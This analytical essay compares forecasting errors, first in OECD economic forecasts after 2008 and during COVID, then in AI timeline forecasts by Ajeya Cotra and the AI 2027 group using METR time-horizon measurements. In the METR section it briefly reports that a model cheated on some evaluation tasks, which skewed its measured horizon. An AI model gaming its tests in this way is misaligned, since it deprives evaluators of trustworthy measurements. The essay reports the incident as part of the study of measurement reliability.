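| OECD used more reports from business contacts | Overlay |
| OECD replaced its own global model with a rented one, NiGEM, from about 2010 | Model change to a supporting tool |
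| OECD revised its method for potential output | Model change to an input |
| OECD published more scenarios and more commentary on risks | Cosmetic for the central forecast |
| IMF and others published ranges, fan charts and probabilities of recession | Change to stated uncertainty, cosmetic for the central forecast |

The financial conditions indices were the most direct response to what had gone wrong, because they measured things that large models often left out. But forecasters use them only as guidance, and nothing requires a country economist to lower a growth forecast by a given amount when an index shows tighter conditions.

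The OECD adopted NiGEM mainly to save the cost of maintaining its own model. One drawback after a surprise, Turner notes, is that staff find it harder to modify an outside model in response to criticism and are less willing to defend it because it is "not their baby".

Short-term indicators brought the clearest measured gain. The typical error of same-year forecasts for the G7 fell from 1.3 points in 1971–81 to 0.7 in 2007–12, and Turner credits the indicator models with much of the later progress. By May, some countries have already published first-quarter GDP, the models are a good guide to the next two quarters, and the last quarter has little effect on calendar-year growth. The models help forecasters notice a recession that has begun. They were late to show the depth of the 2008 contraction but tracked the rest of the downturn and the rebound fairly quickly.

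*Forecasting GDP during and after the Great Recession* (Ollivaud, Pionnier and Schwellnus, 2016) found that models using up to 150 indicators did about as well as the OECD's older models, which used five or six. Both made large errors during the recession, even in forecasts made shortly before the GDP figures came out. Many indicators carry the same information, and each adds its own noise.

A central team that spots a global shock can lower every country's forecast at once, which the separate country economists failed to do in 2008. But if the central team is wrong, it spreads its mistake to every country's forecast. According to Turner, the OECD had arguably become more centralized than most other international organizations by 2014.

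### The pandemic errors

In the next global shock, the COVID-19 pandemic, the OECD's forecasts erred in the opposite direction and were too pessimistic about the recovery. Koelle, Kwak and Brunnengräber (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies and OECD policy advice during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared four editions of the forecasts with later data. In December 2020 the OECD expected GDP in the average member country to regain its pre-pandemic level in late 2022, almost three years after the pandemic began, but the recovery took only five quarters.

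The forecasters had used the financial crisis as a guide to the pandemic. After 2008 the average country took more than three years to recover, and the OECD made comparisons with that crisis and the Great Depression in its first pandemic forecasts. It had been too optimistic about the recovery from the financial crisis, but it was too pessimistic about the recovery from the pandemic. The recessions had different causes. Banks had to repair their finances after 2008, whereas in 2020 governments closed businesses, paid them to keep their workers, and later let them reopen.

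Faulty data made the error worse. In May 2021 official figures showed first-quarter GDP in the average country 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level, but revised figures showed a gap of less than 1 per cent. Statisticians took more than two years to detect the problem fully. As a result, the OECD's estimates of spare capacity were too high in 33 of 38 countries, judged by later estimates. The OECD could not use unemployment to correct them, because job support schemes had broken the usual link between unemployment and output.

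The OECD believed there was plenty of spare capacity, so it expected inflation to stay low. In May 2021 it advised 17 of 21 central banks to leave policy unchanged. In December 2021 it forecast that inflation in the median country had peaked at about 4.5 per cent and would return to 2 per cent within a year. Inflation was already 5.4 per cent that month, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Private forecasters made similar errors.

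Some of the lessons that Koelle and colleagues draw resemble those of 2014.

| Weakness | After the financial crisis | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Links between countries | The OECD had underestimated how shocks spread | Forecasts could have allowed better for a recovery that happened everywhere at once |
| Knowledge of the present | The OECD wanted better short-term indicators | It needs a wider set, and should check which ones worked |
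| Hopeful assumptions | The euro crisis would ease | Supply shortages would be brief, and no more shocks would follow |

The return of the first weakness is the most surprising, because the OECD had strengthened its central guidance to deal with it. Koelle and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much of the error could have been avoided by using the available data better.

Lombardelli is more satisfied with the reforms. She points to a weekly estimate of GDP based on Google searches, and to the two scenarios that the OECD published in June 2020, one with a second wave of infections and one without. She notes that a gloomy forecast can prompt a government to act, so the forecast may turn out wrong even though it was right when made. That may have happened in 2020, when government support was enormous. This effect does not excuse the OECD's inflation forecasts, which she accepts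 consistently underestimated how long inflation would last.

### Whether forecasters now catch recessions earlier

The central forecasts show little sign of improvement. Turner found no trend improvement in year-ahead errors up to 2012. Lombardelli reports that, outside years of major shocks, errors since the financial crisis have been about as large as in earlier decades. The OECD's analysis of forecasts from 1971 to 2012 found that year-ahead forecasts correctly identified fewer than half of the G7's growth slowdowns. Growth can slow without reaching a turning point, so this is an easier test than the one behind Vogel's 6 per cent, and the higher figure isn't evidence of progress.

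OECD researchers have instead tried to estimate the chance of a recession directly. In 2018 they used such estimates to skew the uncertainty range downwards when risks were high. *Fan charts around GDP projections based on probit models of downturn risk* applied the method to the June 2008 forecasts, with models fitted only to earlier data. The range included the extreme outcomes in five of the G7 countries. The method relies on typical warning signs, such as fast growth in credit and house prices, and the researchers say it will not predict atypical downturns.

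A later algorithm called Doombot searches many combinations of such variables for each of 20 countries and keeps the equations that best predict past recessions. Chalaux and Turner (2023), in *Doombot Recession Outlook*, report that it would have given a clear early warning of the financial crisis but a weaker one of the euro crisis. The algorithm began choosing government bond spreads more often only once the data included the euro crisis, too late to help predict it. The result for the financial crisis also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew that credit and housing had been central to that crisis when they chose the pool of variables.

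*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025) improved the algorithm by averaging the predictions of many equations. It now matches the best machine-learning methods, but every method tested did much better over the next four quarters than over the four after that. The newer test also used the GDP figures available when each prediction would have been made. Later revisions would have shown output falling in seven more countries in early 2008 and raised their estimated recession risk by 15 to 30 points. The unrevised figures weakened the warning when forecasters most needed it, and the OECD misjudged the recovery of 2021 for the same reason.

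Doombot's live record is short and mixed. In December 2023 it estimated a recession probability above 50 per cent for two consecutive quarters of 2024 in Germany, France, Finland, Portugal and Sweden. France and Portugal both grew that year, while German output fell slightly. Misses are normal when the odds are close to even. A turn in the house price cycle was the main driver of most of the high estimates for Europe, so the five forecasts are not five independent tests.

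After an energy shock struck in 2026, the OECD replaced the "Projections" section of its previous *Economic Outlook* (OECD, 2025) with one called "Scenarios" in the first edition of the year (OECD, 2026). It listed all the assumptions behind its projections for one scenario, a "time-limited disruption". If readers treat that scenario as the main forecast, the OECD has again published a central forecast in which the trouble soon ends.

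## Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast that transformative AI would most likely arrive around the early 2050s. By "transformative" she meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She has since moved that date earlier. She also wrote down shorter-range predictions for 2025 and 2026 and scored them publicly, sometimes months before they were due.

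### The biological anchors model

Cotra's 2020 model compares the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative AI with the number that AI companies could afford for a single training run in each future year. The forecast is the first year when companies could afford enough operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

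Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training one would take. Several of her reference points, or "anchors", start from the computation a human brain performs. She then asked how long a task the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years, because longer tasks take more training. The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate, more than 10^40 operations, by counting the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She averaged the anchors, giving more weight to those she found more plausible.

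The affordable amount grows because companies spend more, because a dollar buys more computation, and because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the three gives what forecasters call effective computation:

growth in effective computation = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

If the growth rate stays constant, the waiting time is

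years = log(requirement ÷ today's amount) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

In 2022 Cotra moved her median, the date she thought equally likely to be too early or too late, to 2040. One reason she gave was that she now had a more specific and lower bar in mind, AI that could take over AI research. She also thought that training on short tasks might be enough to get there. She offered 2040 as her personal estimate, so it was closer to adjusting the model's forecast by judgement than to revising the model. In 2023 Tom Davidson changed the model by adding a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

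### Which input was wrong

In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's model using data for 2020–25 and projections from the research group Epoch AI. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. Each figure in the table is a yearly multiple, so 3.0 means the quantity triples every year. The assumed figure for computation comes from dividing the other two assumed figures.

| Input | Assumed growth | Growth on Epoch's figures |
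|---|---|---|
| Computation (spending, price and length of training runs) | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computation | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs. Companies now train each leading model for longer, which adds computation even with the same number of chips. They made a much larger error on algorithmic progress.

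About three quarters of the error came from algorithmic progress, measured on a log scale because the inputs multiply. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, roughly the gap that Astral Codex Ten describes, the wait is 22 years at the assumed growth rate. Correcting only the computation inputs shortens it to 18 years, correcting only algorithmic progress shortens it to 13, and correcting both shortens it to 12.

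Bank of England staff did the same thing when they put actual energy prices into their August 2021 forecast to see how much of the inflation miss disappeared. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, and the date moved to 2030. But the Bank knew what inflation had turned out to be, so its staff could measure the error that energy prices did not explain. Nobody yet knows when transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, will arrive, so the corrected date is still a forecast. The fact that many people now expect a similar date is weak evidence for it.

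The requirement side of the model also remains untested. Astral Codex Ten points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the human brain anchor with a planning range of hours to days hardly changes the result. The choice among anchors therefore matters less, but the forecast still depends on the brain being a good guide.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress, the faulty input, than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not at a system nobody has built.

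This was a judgmental adjustment to an input, and it went in the wrong direction. It accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, and the study accounts for the rest. The study measured progress on an easy task, matching an old image model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

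Because Cotra had documented her reasoning, critics could find the weak point early. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that her complicated model rested on a few rough guesses, including one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that progress was faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs that could change. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Using a range of values for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more weight, even with the same central guess.

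### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's best-known recent forecast is about the 50% time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it succeeds at half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

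METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write that curve is

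odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even, or 50 per cent. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a one-hour task and 1 to 2 (33 per cent) on an eight-hour task.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. The people it times on them also know little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

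To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the AI sometimes fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. If an estimate used only five 16-hour tasks, with b equal to 1, an AI that solved three of them would have a horizon of 24 hours. Solving four would raise the horizon to 64 hours, and solving two would lower it to about 11. METR's real estimates are steadier because they use every task, but tasks that an AI nearly always completes do little to help locate the 50% point.

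### The forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by 31 December would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, though she added that METR probably couldn't measure a horizon that long. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

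Cotra explained her reasoning two months later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Time horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised the figure to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Starting from Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, the historical rate gives a time horizon of about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and the 2025 rate gives about 38. Cotra's median was closer to 18 hours than to 38, and her 80th percentile was close to 38.

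She had some reason for caution, because in December 2024 she had predicted higher scores for 2025 than AI achieved on almost every benchmark in a survey. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2 to 24 per cent a week after she answered. Several people whose views she respected also told her that her 2026 predictions were probably a little too optimistic about AI. But she greatly underestimated the leading AI companies' 2025 revenue, predicting $17 billion a year against a reported $30.5 billion, though the starting figure she was given may have been too low.

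### What she changed in March

In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The older doubling rate would have predicted about 6 hours and the faster rate about 7. Both lie inside the interval, so the measurement on its own didn't rule out either trend. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler from very precise instructions, projects that would take one person weeks or months.

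By 5 March she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it, but she did not give a new range.

Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling about every three and a half months. Cotra did not present her guess as a new trend, and she questioned whether the old kind of trend could continue. She argued that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month-long project, and they can nearly always divide one that lasts years. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can handle 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon would then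 rise sharply.

A colleague of Cotra's suggested that the time a large team needs might measure difficulty better than the time one person needs. She doubted that work could be completely divided, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Even so, the possibility made her much less sure of any upper limit for 2026.

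By the standard used for the economic forecasters, this was a new judgement, because Cotra had no written procedure for turning the new data into 100 hours. Someone else with the same data could have arrived at 50 or 200. Her reasoning did change, though. She replaced a smooth extrapolation with an argument about why the curve might bend, and that argument can be tested by checking whether AI agents finish large projects once they can finish the parts.

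Cotra kept one important forecast the same. In January she had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year, which other forecasters told her seemed high. After Opus 4.6 she decided that 10 per cent was about right again, although she could no longer see a solid trend that ruled out full automation by then.

### Her other predictions for 2026

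In January Cotra had also picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave about an 80 per cent chance that AI would be able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each harder one. On 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged them as follows, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task | August | Harder task | August |
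|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding original text game | Not done |
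| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

It was unclear whether the prediction about a mathematics paper had come true. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra thought AI had met the prediction in spirit. AI has since proved much more famous theorems.

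She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected, but the number of completed tasks alone does not establish that. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder task by the end of December. By mid-August it had clearly completed two easier ones, probably a third, and perhaps one harder one, which is about what she had forecast. Progress seemed fast mainly because of mathematics, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

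### The AI, the trend line or the instrument

METR released updated measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

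If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low, but the result was at about her 80th percentile, and one result in five should be at least that high. Her March guess of over 100 hours now looks too high, and she may have overcorrected, as the OECD did when it used the slow recovery after 2008 as its guide to the pandemic. The growth rate implied by her March guess was close to the one METR later found, so the error probably came from the starting point of 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours gives about 75 hours by late November, while the same rate starting from Opus 4.5 gives about 47, much nearer to a working week.

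| Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 | Horizon in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days, the long-run rate | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days, the 2025 rate | 30 hours |
| Reported | about 40 hours |

On these rough numbers, about two thirds of the gap between the long-run trend and the reported horizon came from using the older trend. The OBR had a similar problem when it averaged productivity growth over decades, because the many earlier years outweighed the more relevant recent ones. Cotra noticed the faster rate and gave it some weight, but not enough.

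The rest of the gap may be due to a further acceleration in AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic that found capabilities improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so errors in METR's own task suite are unlikely to have produced it. In January, Cotra had seen only about three months of this faster progress.

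METR's measurements were also becoming unreliable by then. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that even an expanded task suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved most of it. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. According to PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*, this cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. On 8 May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which included the whole upper part of Cotra's range. In June it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 if it excluded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

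Outside analysts have found that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more trustworthy than its estimates of their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

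Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the surprise of 2026, because the leading models had already passed that range, but it is a reason to distrust a straight line fitted to the whole history of horizons.

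METR has since changed what it measures. In its September evaluation, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model cheaply and judging a set of conceptual arguments. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models' evaluation designs have improved, though, from clearly below METR's bar a year earlier to borderline above it for Opus 5.5.

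The time horizon may also overstate how much work AI can do outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. He inferred the METR horizons from scores on other benchmarks, so the ratios are uncertain, but OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real assignments than on METR's original tasks.

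None of this affects how Cotra's January forecast should be scored, because she was predicting the time horizon METR would report. But any horizon METR reports by 31 December will be based on different tasks from the 4 hours 49 minutes she started from. She expected this in January and chose not to adjust for it.

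## The AI 2027 authors and their timeline models

Ajeya Cotra revised her 2026 forecasts by judgement, but the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, uses a written model. The group publishes the model's predictions alongside each forecaster's own adjusted dates, so outsiders can see how much of a forecast comes from the model and how much from the forecaster. Since April 2025 it has moved its dates several years later and then several years earlier.

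The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Two of its five writers, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, have published regular forecasts since.

The title "AI 2027" misled many readers. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. But they thought it could arrive decades later and only a year or two sooner, so their medians were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The group added a note about this in November 2025, but several newspapers still compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change in the forecast look bigger than it was.

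### The April 2025 model and its critics

The AI 2027 scenario drew on a forecast of when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes one method, which extended METR's trend in time horizons to the level a superhuman coder would need. A second method started from the date when AI would max out RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and added time for the gaps between that test and real work. The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028.

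Forecasters who extend a trend have to choose its shape. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, and the next doubling takes five months. Reaching the target takes 11 doublings, or 55 months at a constant rate. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they take 34 months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 50 months. Forecasters still disagree strongly about which shape is right.

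The blogger titotal examined the timeline models at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In response, the AI 2027 group dropped one of its arguments for a curve steeper than exponential, agreed that its RE-Bench dates were inconsistent with its time horizon curve, and admitted that a graph it had posted on social media did not show a typical path of the model. It paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes, but maintained that its main conclusion stood and that publishing the model had been reasonable.

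The error mattered because readers could use the graph to check the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared progress in METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate with the line in the graph and with a central path from the model itself. The time horizon was advancing at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's line, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model's path. Anyone who relied on the graph would have thought progress was about a third slower than forecast, when it was slightly faster. Correcting the graph did not change the model or its dates, but it made the forecast look much more accurate.

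### A new model with later dates

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one did. A significant part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. A randomized trial by METR gave evidence for the lower estimate, finding that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

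The new model simulates the growth of effective computation, as Cotra's did, and includes the effect of AI's help with research on that growth. It also needs an estimate of how much effective computation would fully automate coding, which the first version derived from time horizons. The milestone is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to code. This is slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, so the new definition can't explain the delay.

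This was a model change, and the group's grading exercise supports that. If the group had used the new model in April 2025, actual progress would have been 0.66 to 1.04 times as fast as it predicted, so the new model gives a different path from the same starting point.

Lifland then adjusted the results by hand. He estimated that the automated coder would arrive about a year and a half later than the model's date. He estimated that AI matching top experts at everything would arrive about a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and on the wider economy.

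### The shift back

In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates forward again.

| Forecast published | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Automated coder, Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Much of the April shift was a routine response to new data. METR had released a new version of its test and results for new AI models, and the trend had been faster since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

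Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Neither number came from a measurement, so this was an overlay on an input. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that accounts for about six months of an 18-month shift, or less if doublings get shorter as AI improves.

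The forecasting company FutureSearch had built its own versions of the April 2025 models, and its median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders was 2032. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters describes how the scenario's writers gradually moved their forecasts towards that date during 2025, then abruptly moved them about a year and a half earlier. The comparison treats automated and superhuman coders as the same milestone. Since a superhuman coder is harder to build, the writers' gradual shift was probably a little larger than FutureSearch's chart shows.

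FutureSearch's forecaster also moved from 2032 to 2031, mostly because recent news resembled the scenario. Examples included the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, that learned to hack as a by-product of learning to code. The hacking is some evidence of how fast AI is improving, but the politics is weak evidence of when AI will write all the code. The forecaster acknowledged that it is hard to score a story for accuracy. The one-year change was a judgement, and a small one given how strongly the post describes the parallels.

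### The speed-up model

Time horizons are a limited guide because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added revenue as a guide, along with one they prefer, the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

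They explain it with a simple model. A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, then

months to wait = D × log₂((target speed-up − 1) ÷ (today's speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling applies to the part of the speed-up above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. It reaches 16 after four doublings, or 20 months, and 19 a little over a month later. Counting 21 months from August 2026 gives May 2028.

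| Speed-up today | Wait if it doubles every 5 months | Wait if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 1.7 | 24 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 1.04 | 44 months | 31 months |

Each starting point in the table has some support. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and his figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. These figures give waits of nine months to nearly four years, so the choice of inputs matters far more than the formula.

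The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, which gave a speed-up of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings and implies a doubling time of two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer AI, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff exaggerated the part above 1 by the same factor both times, the doubling time would be unaffected. But the two surveys are hard to compare, because the 1.25x is a median for staff chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean.

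In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, so the speed-up grows faster than exponentially as it nears the target. The model's typical target is 32 instead of 20, which adds three or four months in the simple formula. The revenue guide extrapolates similarly. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and the forecasters guess what revenue would accompany an automated coder.

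The group changed the model by adding the guides. It also fixed a faulty approximation that treated current progress as if humans alone produced it, which would have made the dates too early. Another fix added the time companies need to retrain AI with new algorithms, which slowed the later stages.

### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

Kokotajlo got almost the same date for an automated coder from time horizons, speed-up and revenue, which made him slightly more confident.

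The three methods rely on the same model, though. Each method sets how capable AI must be to count as an automated coder, and the model then predicts when AI will get there. If the model is wrong about how fast AI improves, all three dates will be wrong. The same people also choose the inputs. If Kokotajlo had kept his time horizon requirement at three years in April, that method would have given a later date and the three dates would have agreed less closely.

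The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his speed-up inputs.

How much agreement is worth depends on how closely the errors move together. If three estimates have errors of the same typical size, and any two errors have correlation r, then

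variance of the average's error = (1 + 2r) ÷ 3 × variance of a single error

Averaging cuts the typical error by 42 per cent when r is 0, but by only 7 per cent when r is 0.8. Nobody has measured r for these methods, but it is probably high because they share machinery. The Bank of England's inflation errors had a correlation of 0.97 with private forecasters' errors, even though the forecasts came from different people.

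### Model output and adjusted forecasts

The group's website shows each forecaster's model output, and they publish their adjusted forecasts for comparison. The adjusted dates in August 2026 were as follows.

| Automated coder arrives | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
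| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model, moving its date one month earlier and narrowing the range a little. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. His cut raises the chance of having no automated coder by January 2030 from 30 to 40 per cent.

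Halstead had reasons for both earlier and later dates. Early test results suggested that AI's research judgement was already about as good as human experts', which pointed to earlier dates. The model's computing data were also from the previous December, and he expected more spending on data centres than it assumed. But he thought AI's reliability and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold it back. He also moved the date later to allow for unknown faults in the model.

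Lifland's overlay also rested mainly on unknown faults, plus the possibility that a shortage of good training data would slow progress. He cited his own record. In April 2025 he had chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model's output was December 2028, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more right. But no superhuman coder existed yet and neither date had passed, so he was checking his old forecast against newer forecasts. Three months later he expected AI to do all of AI research, not just the coding, in 2027. Judged against that newer forecast, he had moved the 2025 date in the wrong direction.

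Allowing for unknown faults is reasonable, and the missing retraining time shows that such faults exist. It's less clear that the allowance should always make the forecast later, because a model can omit things that speed up AI progress as easily as things that slow it down.

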